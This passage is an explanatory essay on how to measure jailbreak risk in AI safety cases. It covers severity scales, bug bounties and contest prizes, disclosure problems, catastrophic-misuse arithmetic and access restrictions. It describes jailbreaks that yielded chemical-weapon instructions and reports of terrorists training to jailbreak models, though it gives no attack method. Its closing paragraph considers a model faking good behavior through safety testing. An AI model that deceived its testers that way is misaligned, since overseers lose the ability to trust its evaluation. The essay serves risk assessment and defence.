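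The same case shows that a successful jailbreak can add little risk. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. In the safety case's terms, R was about the same with the jailbroken model as without it.

Anthropic built this comparison into its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, however easy it is to find. The scale has separate ratings for obtaining a jailbreak and for turning it into a working attack. This distinction matters when people share jailbreaks, because only the first person has to discover them. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when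 no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November.

All of this depends on the developer finding out about the jailbreak. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly may avoid detection for a long time. Even a model that is hard to break can still be risky if nobody reads the reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an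 automated reply.

### What a bounty says about effort

Some developers pay people who find jailbreaks, which sets a public price for a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000.

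If someone claims a reward for breaking a system, at least one person probably valued the effort required at less than the reward, though some people also take part for fun or reputation. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in the test of its prototype classifiers, where 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak. An expert who charges $200 an hour would have to succeed within 75 hours to break even on $15,000. If they thought they had a one-in-five chance, they could justify only 15 hours. The unclaimed reward is good evidence that there was no easy jailbreak, but weak evidence of what an attacker with $1 million could have found.

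Rewards also reflect how much the developer wants to know about a flaw. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the company's new maximum for exceptional critical findings in its bug bounty program. That is more than three times the reward for a biology jailbreak, but such flaws aren't necessarily three times as hard to find. Contest prizes are even less like a price for a single finding, because many findings may share the total. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one such contest, with $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

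A bounty can reduce risk even when it measures effort badly, because it gives people who find a flaw an alternative to selling it to criminals and lets the developer repair it. The developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever their price falls to what a novice might pay. These purchases measure a novice's effort more directly than any red team can, but they may encourage people to produce more jailbreaks, and a seller can sell the same one twice.

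The conditions under which effort is measured matter as much as the amount of effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that both companies' biology programs require confidentiality agreements that prevent participants from publishing their findings without permission, even after the flaws are fixed. Some capable people say they won't sign. If they stay away, the programs will make models look harder to break than they are.

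### When one success is a catastrophe

Making attacks take more effort works best as a deterrent against attackers who want many small gains, and less well when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose 100 groups try to cause a catastrophe each year, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To bring this below 1%, the developer would have to cut each group's chance to 0.01%. If a group's chance is proportional to its effort, attacks would have to take 100 times as much effort. At an offense–defense slope of 0.5, that would require 10,000 times as much spending on defense.

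Some of these attackers also don't weigh costs against profits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

One reply is that a model's answer is only part of such an attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult work, which takes time and gives others a chance to intervene. Wealthy attackers can also hire experts, so the model may add less to what they could do anyway. This is a good reply for projects that take months of repeated help, but it fails when a few answers are enough or the harm follows within days. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make in those conditions.

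In such cases, a developer can try to keep the ability away from attackers instead of making it harder to reach. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, although Clymer and colleagues say it is an open question how well this works. It can also train the model to forget the material, but attackers have managed to reverse this. A third option is to limit who gets access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, only to a small number of trusted partners. But Fable 5, the public version, has the same underlying model, so it still relies on its safeguards to stop attackers.

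### Failures without an attacker

Attacker effort is also a poor measure of harm that nobody is trying to cause. A model may give dangerous medical advice to someone who asked an ordinary question, or delete the wrong files. Redwood's adversarial training made its filter harder to break without measurably changing how often it failed on ordinary stories.

Red-teaming is a good way to discover weaknesses because attackers find failures much faster than ordinary users do, and some of those failures would eventually have happened by accident. But it doesn't provide a way to convert minutes of attack into a rate of accidents, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users might never write.

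The work factor fits even less well when a model causes harm on its own initiative, because no outsider has to put in any effort. The safety case covers this risk separately, with an assumption that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm autonomously and an argument that models of 2025 could not reliably fake good behavior throughout safety testing. If a model could do that, the red team would be testing a system that behaves differently after release, and the hours its attacks took would no longer be evidence even about misuse.
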